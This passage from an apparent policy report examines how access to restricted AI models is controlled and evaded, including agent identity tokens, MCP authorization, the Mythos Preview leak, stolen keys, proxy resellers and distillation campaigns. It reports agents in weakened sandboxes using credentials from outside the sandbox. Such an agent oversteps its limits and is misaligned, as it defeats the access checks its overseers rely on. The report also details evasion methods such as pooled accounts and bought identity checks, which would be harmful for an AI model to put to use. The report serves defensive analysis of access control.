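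The bank can fix part of this by storing saved answers separately for each level of access and having the agent reply privately. A more ambitious approach is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the data moves. An answer from Mythos might carry a label that stops the agent from posting it where unapproved people can read it. Zhou and Zhang note that these systems depend on accurate labels and on rules for release. The label also has to stay attached when the agent summarizes the answer or puts it into code, and it is useless once a person copies the text by hand.

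How much this matters depends on what the access control is meant to prevent. If the bank fears that someone will obtain one finished exploit, a single leaked answer is enough to cause the harm. If it wants to keep developers from using Mythos continually to help with break-ins, occasional leaks give them far less help than free use of a shared agent would.

### Proposals for agent identity

A service can't apply the overlap rule unless it can tell which agent is calling and for whom. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has its own identity as well as a model number. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it. For a model gate, an instance identifier is more useful than a product name, because two copies of the same coding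 agent may be working for people with different rights.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues added that an identifier could link helper agents to the agent that started them. This would help against someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and gives each to a different helper. An identifier would also let a service act against one agent without blocking others. But identifiers can be stolen, and they could help attackers target particular agents and their users. Adoption is also difficult because ordinary programs don't have identifiers. A service that deals only with agents can demand one, but a service that also serves ordinary software can't easily do so. Model developers have this problem because agents and simple scripts send requests through the same API.

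*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a design based on existing sign-in systems. It defines authenticated delegation as letting an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions it needs. The user signs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. One token then describes the user and another describes the agent. The user signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two, states the delegation's limits and expiry date, and can include an address for checking whether the user has revoked it. A service that trusts the identity provider can verify all three tokens.

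South and colleagues also recommend expressing the limits as machine-readable rules about resources, because ordinary software can enforce these even when the agent is confused or has been tricked. An instruction such as "don't touch sensitive data" is easy to write, but it is ambiguous, and an attacker may get the model to ignore it. Machine-readable rules suit files and databases better than open-ended tasks, and they suit models very well because an administrator can list every model by name. For users who can't write such rules, a model could translate plain instructions into rules for the user to check, but South and colleagues left the reliability of that translation to later research.

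An agent could also ask a person to approve anything unusual, but South and colleagues warn that people who see too many prompts approve them without reading. A developer who clicks "allow" can expand what the task permits, but can't give themselves access to a restricted model such as Mythos. That request has to go to whoever manages access to Mythos at the bank.

### Standards in 2026

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

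NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on those comments, says that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. Companies can do much of this with existing standards, it says, but many are giving agents their employees' passwords instead. NIST considers consumer services harder, because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Trusted access programs have the same problem, because if a verified bug hunter gives a personal login to an agent, the developer's identity check still shows a verified person.

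NIST has published advice, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October, but the demonstration project is still at an early stage. Chains of agents, where one agent starts another, which then calls a third, remain difficult. WorkOS, which sells identity software, notes that the concept paper treated them as an open question. In April, *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, found that no technical standard covered delegation from beginning to end and that no jurisdiction had settled who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. A company can therefore build the two-name token today, but it can't assume that an outside service will recognize one.

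The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools and data through programs called MCP servers, has spread much further. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of its software development kits. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), use OAuth and bind each token to one server. A server must not accept or pass on tokens issued for any other service. This stops a careless or malicious server from reusing an agent's token elsewhere and prevents some confused deputies.

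MCP authorization is optional, though, and it controls access to MCP servers, not to the model that the agent runs on or calls through an ordinary API. It can restrict access to a model only if a company offers that model as a tool on an MCP server. The company can then use an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June, to decide centrally, through its identity provider, which servers each employee's agents can reach. InfoQ reported that Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta had adopted the extension.

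MCP's approach to long tasks also fits poorly with the overlap rule. When an agent needs a permission that its token lacks, it can ask for a new token, and under the current version it should request the old and new permissions together. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents this as a clarification that helps with long-running work, and it does keep the agent from losing a permission it still needs. But an agent that has run for six hours may hold every permission it has needed at any point. The authorization server should cap each new token at the overlap, and the bank should start a fresh token for each new task.

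### Keeping keys out of reach

All these designs depend on the agent presenting the token it was given. In tests, agents have sometimes used credentials that nobody gave them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

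An agent that uses someone else's key bypasses the overlap rule completely. If it finds an administrator's API key in an old log and calls Mythos with it, the service checks only the administrator's rights, not the user, the agent or the task. Those rights are sufficient, so the service answers. Instructing agents not to use other people's keys may make this rarer, but they can still do it. The bank therefore has to forbid the practice and also keep the keys where agents can't reach them.

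NIST warns that companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that even an agent with strictly limited rights may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more rights. Short-lived credentials help less against an agent, which can use a key within seconds of finding it, than against a thief who finds one weeks later. Tokens that work only with a secret held by their rightful owner are better, because a copied token is useless without the secret. NIST recommends one such method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. However, an agent may also find the secret if it is stored on the same machine.

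A stronger design never gives the agent a reusable key. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP system, a separate custodian holds the credentials. The user approves a precise description of an operation, and the custodian checks the approval and carries out the operation itself. The bank's gateway can do the same job for model calls if it runs on a different machine and the agent's machine can't connect directly to any model provider. A key the agent finds would then be of little use, because the agent couldn't send it to a provider.

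This is hardest to arrange on a developer's own laptop. NIST notes that many developers like to run agents locally under their own user accounts, where an agent can act with the developer's full access. Under MCP's rules, servers that run as local programs are also supposed to take their credentials from the surrounding environment, which an agent on the same machine may be able to read. NIST suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container. Setting one up takes time, and the agent loses access to files and tools that made it convenient, so developers will be tempted to give the container more and more access until the agent can reach their keys again.

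## Access through shared, stolen and resold accounts

People without approval can reach a restricted model through an employee or contractor who has access, a stolen key, a shared subscription, or a paid proxy reseller. An agent that finds an administrator's key can likewise call a model that its user has no right to call. In each case the request comes from an account the developer has already accepted, so any vetting applied to the account holder rather than to whoever is making the request.

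### The Mythos Preview leak

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The same day, a handful of people in a private Discord channel began using the model without permission. They belonged to a group that gathers information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they guessed the model's network address from Anthropic's naming pattern for earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that they knew the pattern from data other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group also relied partly on the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

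Bloomberg made this public two weeks later, on April 21. The group had given Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and could still use the model. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* says that its members were "building simple websites", and that one of them claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. At the time, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical systems in the United States, had no access to Mythos.

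A list of approved callers for this particular model, checked on every request, would most likely have stopped the group. Guessing the model's network address should have produced only an error message, because an address isn't a credential. The reports don't specify the contractor's exact permissions. But a person with proper access to Mythos would have known the address, so the need to guess suggests that the contractor's account had broad permissions that unintentionally covered the model. The wildcard in the bank's allow list was the same mistake. If the contractor did have approval for Mythos and shared it, a list wouldn't have helped. Anthropic would then have needed sign-in tied to the contractor's own device, or a vendor environment that outsiders couldn't enter.

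Better monitoring could have shortened the two weeks. A filter for attack code would not normally flag someone building a website, so Anthropic would have had to check who was calling the model rather than what they asked. The project had only about 50 organizations, so someone could have compared the list of callers with the list of members every day.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the member companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". That is plausible, and it means that counting organizations understates how many people are in a restricted group. Lindner also concluded that if a Discord group could breach the model, China must already have done so. That is a guess, although Anthropic's reply doesn't rule it out.

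### Stolen keys

Someone with stolen credentials can use an AI service without the account holder's help. The best-documented case involves a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), its members collected customer credentials exposed in public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services would do and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited content, such as sexual images of celebrities. Some members created the tools, others adapted and supplied them at various prices, and buyers made the images, which numbered in the thousands, according to CyberScoop.

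Microsoft discovered the stolen keys in late July 2024, according to TechTarget. In December it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, which let it seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four of them, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, whose names it withheld to protect possible criminal investigations.

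Microsoft presents the case as a strong deterrent, citing members' panic when the court papers became public. Members speculated about who the defendants were, and several apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. The seizure hurt this group, but Microsoft doesn't say how many customers found another seller. In one of the emails Microsoft received, an informant described a proxy with over 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft didn't vouch for.

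The customers whose keys the group used are innocent victims. A developer that sees the abuse has to cut off the key, so a hospital or a shop may lose its service the same day. The lawsuit took five months to prepare. Short-lived credentials protect these customers better because they limit the damage without waiting for a court.

### Shared subscriptions

People also share accounts they have paid for. A flat monthly subscription costs much less than paying per request for the same amount of use, so several people can save money by splitting one plan. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, gives the example of a $200 plan that a seller divides among several users, each with an hourly allowance. The US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI report in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that Chinese AI companies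 bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers.

OpenAI's terms, as *KeyPooling* (2026) summarizes them, ban sharing, renting or reselling accounts and selling or transferring API keys, though a customer may build a product on the API for its own users. Programmers have written software for such practices anyway. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI services into a separate API, 93 percent of them started in 2026. About a fifth of the 1,588 connections the study traced could choose among several accounts, which lets one person use up several people's free allowances. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

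These projects matter less for safety than their number suggests, because free accounts don't include access to restricted models. They mostly cost the developer money. The concern is that commercial resellers rely on the same software practices, and perhaps the same people.

### How resellers make money

When a request comes through a proxy reseller, the developer sees the reseller, not the customer. In China people call these services transfer stations. The three US agencies describe them as a gray market that Chinese AI companies use to get around regional restrictions, evade safeguards and make requests hard to trace. The business isn't well hidden. In The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of an office building in Beijing's university district says that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

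Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. The network spread requests across Anthropic's own API and several cloud platforms, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned. It also mixed rival AI companies' distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

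Qian thinks the official accounts are wrong to treat this market as something a few AI laboratories designed. Most of the customers she describes are students, professors, programmers and small companies who want a good model at a low price. Both descriptions can be true of the same network, but they have different policy implications. Pressure on six companies might close the market if the laboratories were its only customers, but it will survive without them if ordinary programmers spend enough to sustain it.

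Resellers usually charge about one yuan, or roughly 14 US cents, for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Qian gives three explanations for the discount. Resellers obtain access cheaply through free credits, unused quotas, educational discounts and divided subscriptions, and in some cases through accounts paid for with stolen cards. They may also supply a cheaper model than the customer ordered, or overstate how much the customer used. And they can keep the prompts and answers and sell them, perhaps as training data. Some Chinese developers say the profit comes from these sales. Qian relies partly on public discussions and informal conversations, and acknowledges that nobody has verified systematic sales of customers' records.

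Few participants run the whole resale chain. Some people register accounts in bulk, others supply telephone numbers or payment cards, the transfer station handles the traffic, and smaller sellers buy from it wholesale. When a developer shuts down one station, the station's suppliers and customers therefore remain, and Qian expects a replacement within hours.

### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

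If resellers often substitute weaker models, their sales overstate how much access buyers get to restricted ones. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, then tested three of them closely. They fingerprinted 24 endpoints by comparing their answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and 11 didn't match the advertised model. Two of the three services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked like those of a small open-weight model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through the official API and about 37 percent through the resellers.

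In trials where Zhang and colleagues knew the true model, their method wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 percent of the time. That rate would produce fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints on average, so chance alone doesn't explain the 11 mismatches. But in a few of them, the test identified a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. Some mismatches may come from careless routing or errors in the test. All three services also passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model.

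Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They asked factual questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. In the first test, 7 of the 10 services that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers from the real models, compared with 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. With so few services, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of service and model had changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse, so a buyer who tests once can't rely on the result.

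Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) than the official API did for identical requests. At one of them, Wu and colleagues could confirm from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens. Four returned instructions to use software tools after the researchers had switched tools off, which could be dangerous if a program carries out such instructions automatically. Wu and colleagues don't accuse any service of fraud, since hidden instructions or stored answers could also explain the differences. They tested only services with English websites and ordinary card or PayPal payments, so their figures may not apply to Chinese transfer stations.

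Substitution does little to protect a developer's model from unauthorized access. In the first test, answers from three of the 10 cheap services were indistinguishable from the official ones, and a buyer can try several sellers until one supplies the real model. Substitution mostly cheats buyers who can't tell the difference, including scientists who publish results under the name of a model they may never have used.

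### Bans by region and ownership

Anthropic had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies used it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibited this by extending the ban to organizations controlled by companies in unsupported regions, including any that they own by more than 50 percent, wherever those organizations operate. Anthropic's reason was that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever the employees would prefer.

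An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. The rule also cuts off honest employees of the affected subsidiaries. For example, a programmer in Singapore whose employer has a Chinese parent loses access however harmless the work is, and can't regain it through good conduct.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese financial company Ant had given its staff corporate Claude accounts. Staff reached the accounts through an internal network connected to a Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, and other companies used foreign subsidiaries' accounts on Microsoft's cloud. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic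 Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* notes that these workarounds reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but neither US nor Chinese law, so the main risk was losing the account.

An ownership rule is easiest to enforce when the customer signs up under its own name and someone can look up its shareholders. It does little to stop an engineer who pays with a personal card and files an expense claim. The ban may still have kept out cautious companies, and some Chinese firms were already moving to Chinese models. Nobody has published a count of how many companies stopped using Claude because of the ban.

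### Identity checks on flagged accounts

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity, which may include taking a selfie. The check appears when a user wants particular capabilities or when the account looks suspicious. In *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa expected it to threaten the many Chinese businesses that had been getting around the restrictions. The check makes disposable accounts harder to set up, because a false address and a borrowed phone number are no longer enough.

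The resellers' suppliers responded by looking for real faces. Qian reports that agents recruit people in lower-income countries to complete the check for accounts that others will use. A black market had earlier sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each. People who sell their identity this way can end up with fraudulent bank accounts in their names. The check is also far from universal. Qian was still using Claude in mainland China without having triggered it.

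Honest users can lose their accounts by mistake. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude's account bans, reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all reasons. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 percent of those appealed. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because someone who ran a thousand fake accounts won't appeal most of the bans, and an honest user may switch to a competitor instead of appealing. One adult in China, who had used Claude for over a year and at first wrote only in English to avoid notice, lost the account because Anthropic's system classified the owner as under 18.

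袁 also cites the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, which reports that about 5 to 7 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, and 袁 only infers that Chinese users account for a large part of it. But it shows that a developer earns a lot from rule-breakers before it catches them, so stricter checks reduce its income as well as its risk.

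### Tighter enforcement from July 2026

After the Financial Times report, Anthropic said it was constantly updating its detection systems and working with partners to ban accounts. It had begun checking signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, and pursuing the transfer stations. Around the same time, users learned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had contained hidden code that could flag people in China or with links to a Chinese laboratory. The Decoder reported in *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* that an Anthropic employee called this an experiment from March against account abuse. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, told its staff to stop using Claude Code.

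A time zone is weak evidence on its own, since an American engineer visiting Shanghai has the same one as a local reseller. The hidden code did more damage to trust, because programmers give such a tool access to their files. A company that wants its customers to be open about who they are should tell them what its software reports about their computers.

In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described a market that was still expanding rapidly, with brokers reselling account tokens to users in China. The new measures hadn't made Claude hard to get, but demand was also rising, and the market might have grown even faster without them.

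Anthropic's updated policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026, makes both a user's location and a company's ownership conditions of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* found that some users reported losing their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. A passport is poor evidence of location because it shows citizenship, not residence. A Chinese citizen living in Toronto is in a supported country but could reasonably hesitate to verify.

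### Sharing warning signs

A network that spreads its requests over several companies may look ordinary to each of them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. In April, according to PC Gamer, the White House promised to share what it knew and help companies coordinate. The Chinese embassy called the accusations behind the plan slander. The three agencies' September advisory again asked model developers, cloud platforms and resellers of API access to compare what they see.

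The agencies suggest watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription price would normally buy, new accounts that reach their limits immediately, and individual plans with the traffic of a large company. Anthropic also looks for accounts that share payment methods or send requests in step with one another. These signs suit the problem well because a reseller has to use its accounts heavily to make money. But a programmer who leaves an agent running all night on a new subscription will show some of them too. If companies share the flag without explaining it, that programmer could lose several services over one mistake and would have to appeal to each company separately.

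Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, which it says fraudsters exploited most often, so legitimate students and new companies now face more checks. The networks had already adapted to monitoring by mixing different customers' traffic, and the agencies describe systems that automatically switch routes when a developer blocks one. Anthropic didn't report in its announcement how many accounts it caught with other companies' help, so it is hard to judge how much sharing between companies adds.

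### Who gives up

These measures affect mildly curious people differently from those who need the model every day. According to ChongLuaDao (2026), users in China without much technical skill buy ready-made accounts on shopping sites. Anthropic soon locks many of these accounts, which buyers accept if they only want to try Claude for a few days. Such buyers will often settle for a Chinese model after losing an account or two.

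A determined user can pay a reseller that takes on the risk of account bans, or work for a company that arranges access. According to ASIS International, the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies and intermediaries after American developers tightened their controls.

Resellers charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official prices, so many customers save money by evading access controls. This weakens the usual defense of such controls, which is that they needn't be perfect if they make evasion expensive. Customers do give up privacy and reliability, since the reseller can read every prompt and may supply the wrong model. Those risks could deter a company with trade secrets or a criminal who fears blackmail, but are unlikely to deter a student.

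### Whether small vetted tiers leak less

The main argument for small tiers is that resellers could not easily replace the accounts in them. A network of 20,000 accounts depends on replacing each one quickly and cheaply. A member of Anthropic's upper tiers has a verified legal name and at most 75 approved users, and nobody can quickly create another. Heavy use by strangers would also stand out more among a few hundred organizations than among millions of subscribers. The two reseller studies covered only models that ordinary customers could buy, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.

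The public record fits this argument. Resellers openly sell access to mass-market Claude, and the three agencies say that the Chinese company Moonshot AI extracted significant data from Fable 5. The best-known case for Mythos Preview involves a handful of people who made websites.

Resold access is easier to discover than stolen access. Resellers have to advertise, so researchers and journalists can find them, while a spy with a contractor's password has every reason to stay quiet. The Discord group became known because its members showed a journalist what they could do, and by then they had had access for two weeks. There has therefore been at least one such leak, but one known case is little basis for estimating the total. That leak also began on the day of the announcement, when the fewest organizations had approved access.

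A leak from a vetted tier can also do more harm. Someone who buys resold access to Fable is still subject to Fable's filters, but an intruder with a Mythos member's credentials gets the same weights with looser cybersecurity filters. A leak from a small tier could reach a thousand times fewer people and still be more dangerous if one of them is a capable attacker.

Developers could make the comparison much easier by publishing, for each restricted tier, how many unapproved callers they found, how long each had access, and whether the developer or someone else first noticed the access.

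## Copying a restricted model through its answers

A company that has saved enough of a model's answers can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The company then no longer needs an account with the developer, whereas a reseller's customer loses access to the model when the developer closes the account. The developer can do much less after distillation, because a ban doesn't take back the answers or give the developer any control over the new model.

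### How one model learns from another

The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, then picks one. In the classic form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student sees all of the teacher's probabilities and learns to reproduce them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, most of the leading models don't reveal these numbers. An outsider who gets only the text trains the student to find that text probable, by reducing a number called the loss:

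L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave that token based on the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 if the probability was 0.9. Training changes the student's weights to lower the total loss over a very large number of answers.

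The teacher's text is enough to train a student to copy it, because the choices in many answers reveal the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that at one point in a proof the teacher tries one method 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent. A thousand answers will show about 700 uses of the first and 300 of the second, and the student gets the lowest loss by matching those proportions. The copier needs more answers than someone who could see the probabilities directly, but doesn't need the teacher's weights, code or training data.

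The most useful text for copying a model is its reasoning trace, the working it writes before its final answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the outputs of commercial models and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The Llama model solved 0.8 percent of the problems before training, 3.4 percent after training on questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 percent after training on traces from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Part of that jump may come from learning how to set out an answer, since the starting score was so low. Traces helped much less on MATH, a harder test, where the model scored 11 percent after training on final answers alone and 12 to 16 percent after training on traces.

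*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports larger gains on hard problems. A four-billion-parameter student model that learned from GPT-5.2's text output improved by 21 to 41 percentage points on four sets of contest mathematics problems. Its scores on three other tests, covering science, health and instruction following, rose by less than two points.

A copier can also use the teacher to invent training problems, clean up data and grade a student's attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes companies using American models in these ways. Grading matters because the best models now learn a lot through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. A strong model can grade long pieces of code that a simple program can't.

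### What carries over to the copy

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that a student that matches its teacher on one test may have lost a good deal elsewhere. The student's smaller size is one reason. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares DeepSeek's R1 model with students trained on its outputs. On a graduate-level science test, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

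Copying a model through its answers doesn't reliably copy its safeguards. The filters around a model like Fable are separate programs, so a copy doesn't include them. The copy could in principle learn the refusals trained into the original, but *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites research showing that distilled models often lose the original model's safety training.

A filter on dangerous subjects may also protect less than it seems to. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Anthropic's own experiments, in which distillation helped a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the effect is large, a company could improve its own model's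 biology abilities by training it on Fable's programming answers, without ever triggering the biology filter.

However, a copier can learn only from the answers it receives, and this has limited copying to some extent. Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.AI, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. According to Anthropic, it gave up because Fable's filters spoiled the results, then switched to collecting answers from Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

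Vetting also seems to help, since Anthropic hasn't observed any attempt to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But that protection ended for everything outside the filtered subjects when Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.

Someone using a stolen account still has to get past the developer's filters, while a copy has only the safeguards its new owner adds. The owner may also publish the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China noted that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

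### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it gave new figures for two of them and named other companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
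| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | None | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Anthropic may have become better at finding the campaigns, so the real growth could be smaller. The counts also cover different activities. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

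In February Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same behavior. The details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic also watched MiniMax collect data before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

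Some companies obtained Claude's answers without having to invent prompts. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that the customers thought a Chinese model had answered. One customer, whom Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, was analyzing camera footage of a person under surveillance. Anthropic's rules bar that customer from using Claude, but the customer gained access without ever trying to get around them. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company.

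### What the US government added

The NSA, CISA and FBI said in their September advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had been extracting data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also said that Moonshot had used Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, and that distillation was "the critical core" of the companies' development.

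The advisory's details are hard to rely on. Its list of teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they didn't explain the discrepancy. They also didn't estimate how much any model improved.

In November, the two House committees similarly found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Their seven-month investigation included classified briefings and drew on the agencies' advisory, so their finding doesn't independently confirm the advisory. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. These companies could explain why they use Chinese models, but probably not how Moonshot trained one.

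### Why a limit on each account doesn't work

The obvious defense is to limit how much each account may use. But the February campaigns averaged 16 million ÷ 24,000, or about 667 exchanges per account. Anthropic didn't say how long they lasted. If they ran for 90 days, that is about seven exchanges a day, fewer than many office workers would send. Other campaigns allow a similar calculation:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
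|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | 90 (assumed) | 7 |
| Moonshot passing on customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its busiest | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

The fourth row uses figures that Anthropic disclosed in June, as reported in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy organization. These are averages, and some accounts were surely much busier than others.

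Limiting each account to 100 exchanges a day would not have affected a typical account in the first four rows. It would have affected Alibaba at its busiest, but Alibaba could have kept up the same rate with 30,000 accounts instead of the 25,000 it used that spring. A limit low enough to stop the February campaigns would make Claude useless for ordinary work. Developers therefore have to find out which accounts belong together.

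### Defenses and what they cost honest users

Anthropic looks for signs that accounts belong to one network and tries to identify the organization behind it, so that it can ban the accounts together. A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary, but Anthropic has seen variations on such a request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, which is unusual. Linking accounts is a sound approach because it can reveal such patterns, but it never finds every account. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

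Linking accounts reduces honest users' privacy, because the developer has to compare their requests with other people's. The developer may also close their accounts by mistake if they share a network or a reseller with someone copying the model. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use, and linking accounts involves this tradeoff.

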